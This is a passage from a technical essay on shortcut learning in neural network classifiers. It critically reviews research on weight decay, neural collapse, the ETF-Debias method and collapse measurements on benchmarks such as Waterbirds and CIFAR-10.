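| Noise variance of the body score | r for LDA | Minority error, LDA | Error, body score alone |
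|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | almost 100% | 31% |
| 1 | 4.5 | 99.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.25 | 1.1 | 60% | 2.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.03% | almost 0% |

Early reliance on the background would therefore correct itself if the body score kept improving, but learning the background first weakens the signal that improves that score. Under the logistic loss, each example changes the network in proportion to 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. At the start of training, p̂ is about 0.5 for every photograph, so the average of 1 − p̂ is also about 0.5, and the minority examples supply 5% of the total.

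If the network then learns only the background, the best probabilities it can give the correct class are 0.95 for majority examples and 0.05 for minority examples. The average of 1 − p̂ falls to 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, about a fifth of its starting value, and half of it now comes from the minority examples. The average falls to 0.02 at 99% agreement and approaches zero at 100%, where the network can become ever more certain without making a mistake.

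The network may also use the remaining signal to memorise. A large network can fit each minority photograph through its individual details, as the maximum-margin classifier did with noise features. Once it has, p̂ is close to 1 for every training example, and the body score stops improving.

### When networks abandon a shortcut

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, varied the agreement rate, which they write as ρ. They added borders to the pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, using a different colour for each kind. They trained a small network for 200 passes through the data, then tested it on pictures without borders. Its accuracy was 78.2% when the colour had matched the label in half of the training pictures, 74.8% at 80% agreement, 58.5% at 95%, and 10.2% at 100%, which is no better than guessing. This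 is what one would expect if a more reliable shortcut leaves less signal for learning the objects.

Their own explanation is different. They assume that a network needs larger weights to classify by the shortcut than by the objects. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, then slowly moves the network from the shortcut to the objects. They prove that under this and other assumptions the move takes a number of steps proportional to

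(1/(ηλ)) · ln(V_sc/V_st),

where η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and V_sc and V_st are the squared lengths of the weights for the shortcut and object solutions. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.1 and a threefold difference in squared length, this comes to about 11,000 steps, up to a constant factor.

The evidence for this account is weak. The predicted relation between delay and weight decay did not hold on the bordered pictures. At 95% agreement, the small network's accuracy on pictures without borders was 58% to 69% with weak weight decay and 55% to 58% with moderate weight decay, although the theory predicts that moderate values work better. A larger network, ResNet-18, did fit the theory, with accuracies of 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7% at weak, moderate and strong weight decay. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7% and 9% at every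 setting. On CelebA, with smiling as the label and blond hair as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy fell from 89.1% to 87.0% as weight decay increased.

The central assumption is also doubtful. Truong and Truong argue in one place that shortcut solutions have larger weights and in another that they have smaller ones. In the maximum-margin calculation, a shortcut with a large scale allowed smaller weights to fit the training data, so weight decay would favour the shortcut. Shrinking weights also don't show that a network has changed which features it uses. In one version of ResNet-18, the squared length of the weights fell by 67% from its peak, but the network scored only 50.5% on pictures without borders, compared with 69.8% for a version without normalisation layers.

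### Neural collapse

If training continues long after a network classifies every training example correctly, its last-layer features can undergo what Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) called *neural collapse*. The features of all training examples in a class converge to their class mean. The class means become equally distant from the overall mean and spread as far apart as possible around it, so two classes lie in opposite directions and three lie 120 degrees apart. The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean, and the network assigns each example to the class with the nearest mean.

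The usual measure of the first property compares within-class with between-class scatter:

NC1 = (1/K) tr(Σ_W Σ_B†).

Here Σ_W is the average within-class covariance of the features, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † marks the pseudoinverse, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. With two classes, NC1 is half the ratio of within-class to between-class variance along the difference-in-means direction. This is half the reciprocal of Fisher's criterion for that direction, so Fisher's criterion goes to infinity as the network collapses.

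*Neural Collapse Is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) uses a simpler measure than NC1, tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B), and the two can differ widely. For example, a representation might have a body score with class means of ±1 and a variance of 0.25, and a brightness feature with the same mean in both classes and a variance of 100. The simpler measure is then about 100, but NC1 is 0.125 because the pseudoinverse gives no weight to directions in which the class means coincide. A representation can therefore have a low NC1 and still vary a lot in nuisance features.

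Complete collapse by the simpler measure removes all variation within each class, at least on the training data. Bright and dark photographs of waterbirds end up at the same point, as do photographs of waterbirds on water and on land. The choice of last-layer classifier then no longer matters. For two classes, the difference in means, the maximum-margin classifier and LDA with any positive λ all give the direction of the line joining the two points.

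Collapse does not show which feature a network used to classify an example. For instance, one network could classify by the bird's body, while another classifies by the background and has memorised the 5% of training photographs where the background doesn't match the bird. Both can have fully collapsed training features. On a new photograph of a waterbird on land, the network that uses the body puts the features near the waterbird mean, while the one that uses the background puts them near the landbird mean.

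A theorem by Súkeník and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. It covers residual networks and transformers that have normalisation layers and are trained with a penalty on large weights and equally common classes. As the number of layers grows, the solutions with the lowest training loss come ever closer to complete collapse. The proof shows that a deep enough network can move the features of its training examples almost freely, and the loss is then lowest when all the features of a class share a single point. For the standard losses, the only condition on the data is that identical inputs have the same label. The theorem would hold even for randomly assigned labels, so collapse can't be evidence that a network has found the core feature. The theorem also concerns the best possible solutions, which ordinary training may not reach.

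### Collapse on data with a shortcut

A shortcut can still affect whether a network collapses. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained networks for 500 passes on ordinary CIFAR-10 and on a version in which each class had its own type of image corruption, such as blur or noise. The corruption matched the class in 95% of the training images. On the ordinary data, the measures of all three properties (tight classes, evenly spread means and aligned weights) converged to zero.

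Training on the corrupted data had two stages. For about the first 60 passes, accuracy on majority images rose quickly and the collapse measures fell. Then the measures stopped falling. The training loss later reached zero, but accuracy on minority images stayed low, which suggests that the network had memorised the minority training images. Wang and colleagues also saw the second stage begin after about 60 passes on coloured digits, and after about 90 on photographs of cats and dogs with fur colour as the shortcut.

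A simple calculation reproduces the fall and the plateau. If the features of the waterbird network depend only on the background, with levels of ±1, the within-class variance is 1 − ρ² = 0.19 and the between-class variance is ρ² = 0.81. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is then 0.23. Detecting water more precisely can't reduce it, because 5% of each class has the background typical of the other class. For ten classes with the mismatched 5% spread evenly over the other corruptions, the ratio is 0.12. The ratio can fall further only if the network moves the features of the minority examples.

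The network may do that on the training images only. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they measured collapse on training or test images. With zero training loss, nearly all minority training images must be on the correct side of the boundary, so the training features could be much closer to collapse than the test features. A stall on test images would mean that the network had failed to generalise, whereas a stall on training images would mean that memorised examples stay away from their class mean even when the network classifies them correctly.

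Wang and colleagues attribute the stall to the order of learning. Each image pulls the classifier's weights for its class towards the image's own features, with a strength of 1 − p̂. Early in training the majority images dominate this pull, so the weights line up with the corruption. The features then move towards those weights, and each change reinforces the other. Later, each minority image pulls harder than each majority image, but there are too few minority images to undo the alignment. The experiments fit this account, but they would also fit accounts in which the corruption is simply the better predictor.

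### Supplying the shortcut during training

If the trouble begins when the network learns the shortcut, one remedy is to supply the shortcut directly. Wang and colleagues' method, ETF-Debias, assigns a fixed vector to each value of the shortcut and spaces these vectors as evenly as collapsed class means. During training, the classifier receives the network's features together with the vector for the image's shortcut value. At test time, zeros replace that vector. The method needs shortcut labels for the training images but not for new ones.

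In the two-class model, once the classifier has learned to use the fixed vector, p̂ is 0.95 for a majority example and 0.05 for a minority example. Each group then contributes the same total gradient magnitude, 0.95 × 0.05, as if the groups had been balanced. Ordinary training reaches the same balance after it has learned the background, but by then the background is part of the network's own features and can't be set to zero.

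The network could still learn its own copy of the background. In the earlier logistic regression example with 95% agreement, r was 0.53 and the minority error was 22%. If the fixed vector carries the background's whole weight, replacing it with zeros at test time lowers r to zero and the minority error to 4.8%. If the learned features contain an equally large copy, a small penalty on the weights splits the background's weight equally between the two, and replacing the fixed vector with zeros lowers r only to 0.27 and the minority error to 11%. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues add a second loss that trains the classifier to predict the shortcut from the fixed vector alone.

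The paper compares ETF-Debias with six other methods, three of which also use shortcut labels. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, for some of the 16 settings.

| Data (label, shortcut) | Minority share in training | Ordinary training | Best of six other methods | ETF-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (digit, colour) | 1% | 48.5 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 (object, corruption) | 0.5% | 17.1 | 36.7 | 40.1 |
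| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 39.5 | 62.4 | 65.3 |
| Portraits (age, gender) | 5% | 78.9 | 87.4 | 94.0 |
| Cats and dogs (species, fur colour) | 1% | 52.0 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| People in action (action, place) | 5% | 79.3 | 82.0 | 83.7 |

ETF-Debias had the highest accuracy in 15 of the 16 settings, although it led by only 0.1 points in two of the coloured-digit settings. For the last three datasets in the table, the test images come entirely from the minority groups, so the results don't show whether the method lowers accuracy on majority images. For the first two datasets, the paper describes test sets in which half of the images are majority images. The real share was probably much smaller, because a network that had learned the shortcut should get almost all of the majority images right, and ordinary training reached only 17.1% accuracy.

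The comparison also leaves out the simplest use of shortcut labels, balancing the groups. In a further test, random fixed vectors did much worse than evenly spread ones. The two-class model doesn't predict this, because any two distinct vectors identify the background equally well. The length or spacing of the vectors may affect how quickly the classifier starts relying on them.

### Four benchmarks without collapse

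Hill and colleagues measured collapse because they thought it might explain why last-layer retraining works. If the training features of each class had collapsed to a point, the original last layer could not have learned from the differences between majority and minority examples. Held-out features would still show those differences, so retraining on them might find a better classifier.

They fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI and tracked NC1 throughout training. NC1 fell during the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly constant. They found no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four datasets within the standard training length, and NC1 had still not approached zero after more than three times as many steps. NC1 on training data and NC1 on held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. Swin-Tiny, an image transformer,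 gave similar results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

The features were so numerous that storing the two covariance matrices would have taken at least 144 gigabytes. Hill and colleagues therefore estimated the trace. For a matrix M and a random vector z whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of zᵀMz equals tr(M), and computing zᵀMz requires holding only a few vectors in memory. They used ten random vectors for the image datasets and three for the text datasets.

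They argue that so few vectors are enough because the relative error shrinks as the number of features grows. The error shrinks this way only if many directions contribute to the trace, but with two classes Σ_B has variance in only one direction. Their variance formula then gives a relative standard error of at least √(2/10), or 45%, with ten vectors and 82% with three, before averaging over three training runs. Estimates this rough can't establish small differences between training and held-out data, though a fall by several orders of magnitude would still have been visible.

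These measurements agree with those of Wang and colleagues on data with a shortcut, where both groups found that networks failed to collapse completely. Wang and colleagues observed complete collapse on ordinary CIFAR-10, but Hill and colleagues had no comparable dataset without a shortcut. The incomplete collapse that Hill and colleagues found could be due to the shortcuts or to several other differences in design.

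Training length alone is an unlikely explanation. With batches of 256 images, 500 passes through CIFAR-10 take about 98,000 steps. Twenty passes through CelebA in batches of 32 take about 102,000, and Hill and colleagues trained for more than three times as long. But their steps were very small, with an initial learning rate of 0.00001, whereas Wang and colleagues used 0.01 for their own method on the corrupted images. Even many steps that small may leave pretrained features nearly unchanged.

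The two groups also seem to have measured different layers. ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its classifier, but Hill and colleagues report 100,352, which is 2,048 for each of 49 positions in the image. For MultiNLI, their 98,304 features are 768 for each of 128 positions in the text. They apparently measured the features before the network combines them into the representation its classifier uses. At that stage, photographs with the bird in different places can have different features even if their combined representations are similar. A direct test of the shortcut's role would be to train the same network for equally long on two versions of Waterbirds, with and without the correlation, and measure the features its classifier receives.

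### Features that remain without predicting the label

A network that has not collapsed can keep information it doesn't use. In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) coloured the small clothing images in FashionMNIST with ten colours. They varied how closely colour matched clothing type over six levels, from random to perfect, and trained five networks at each level. They then fitted linear probes to predict colour from the features each network passed to its two-layer classifier.

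The probes could read the colour even when it was random, which makes it a nuisance feature in the terms used here, though Walker and colleagues call it "spurious". No probe could have read it if each class had collapsed to a single point. The networks had trained for only ten passes, so collapse might have come later. It might also have occurred in the classifier's hidden layer. The experiment had no untrained networks for comparison. Random filters also respond to colour, so the result shows that colour information survived training, not that the networks learned it.

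To find out whether the classifier responded to the colour, they also probed centroids, their term for the sum of the gradients of the classifier's outputs with respect to the features it receives. In a network built from piecewise linear units, this sum changes only when an image switches some of the units on or off. The probes could read the colour from the centroids only to the extent that it predicted the type of clothing. As in the earlier distinction between activation patterns and weights, a feature can be present in a representation without affecting the decision.

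The centroid test can also miss features that a classifier uses. A purely linear classifier has the same gradients, and therefore the same centroid, for every image. A probe would find no colour information in that centroid even if the classifier relied only on colour.

### Losses that reward class separation

Some training methods directly optimize for tight, well-separated classes. Deep LDA trains a network with an objective based on Fisher's criterion. Supervised contrastive learning pulls together the features of examples with the same label and pushes apart those of examples with different labels. The two measures of collapse help show the drawbacks such a loss can have.

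Suppose a network trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds has a feature that distinguishes gulls from ducks. The feature varies within the waterbird class but doesn't move the class means. A loss based on tr(Σ_W)/tr(Σ_B) penalises this feature because the variation adds to the within-class scatter. A loss based on NC1 is unaffected by it. Ordinary logistic loss doesn't directly penalise it, since the last layer can set its weight to zero. If someone later wants to reuse the network to tell gulls from ducks, a loss that shrinks variation in every direction will have removed the feature they need.

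The same loss can also entrench a shortcut. For example, suppose the body score has a noise variance of 0.25, and the background has a noise variance of 0.01 and agrees with the class 95% of the time. If the network keeps both as separate features on the standard scale, the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter is 1.81/0.45 = 4.0. If it keeps only the LDA projection, which is the body score plus 1.125 times the background, the ratio is 8.05. No linear map of the two features does better, because adding a second direction with a lower ratio reduces the overall ratio. The loss therefore rewards the network for merging the body score and the background into one number.

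Before the merger, the shortcut is easy to correct by refitting the last layer on balanced groups, which sets r to zero and gives an error of 2.3% in every group. After the merger, a new last layer can only move the threshold or reverse the sign. With the threshold at zero, the minority error stays at 60%, even on perfectly balanced data.
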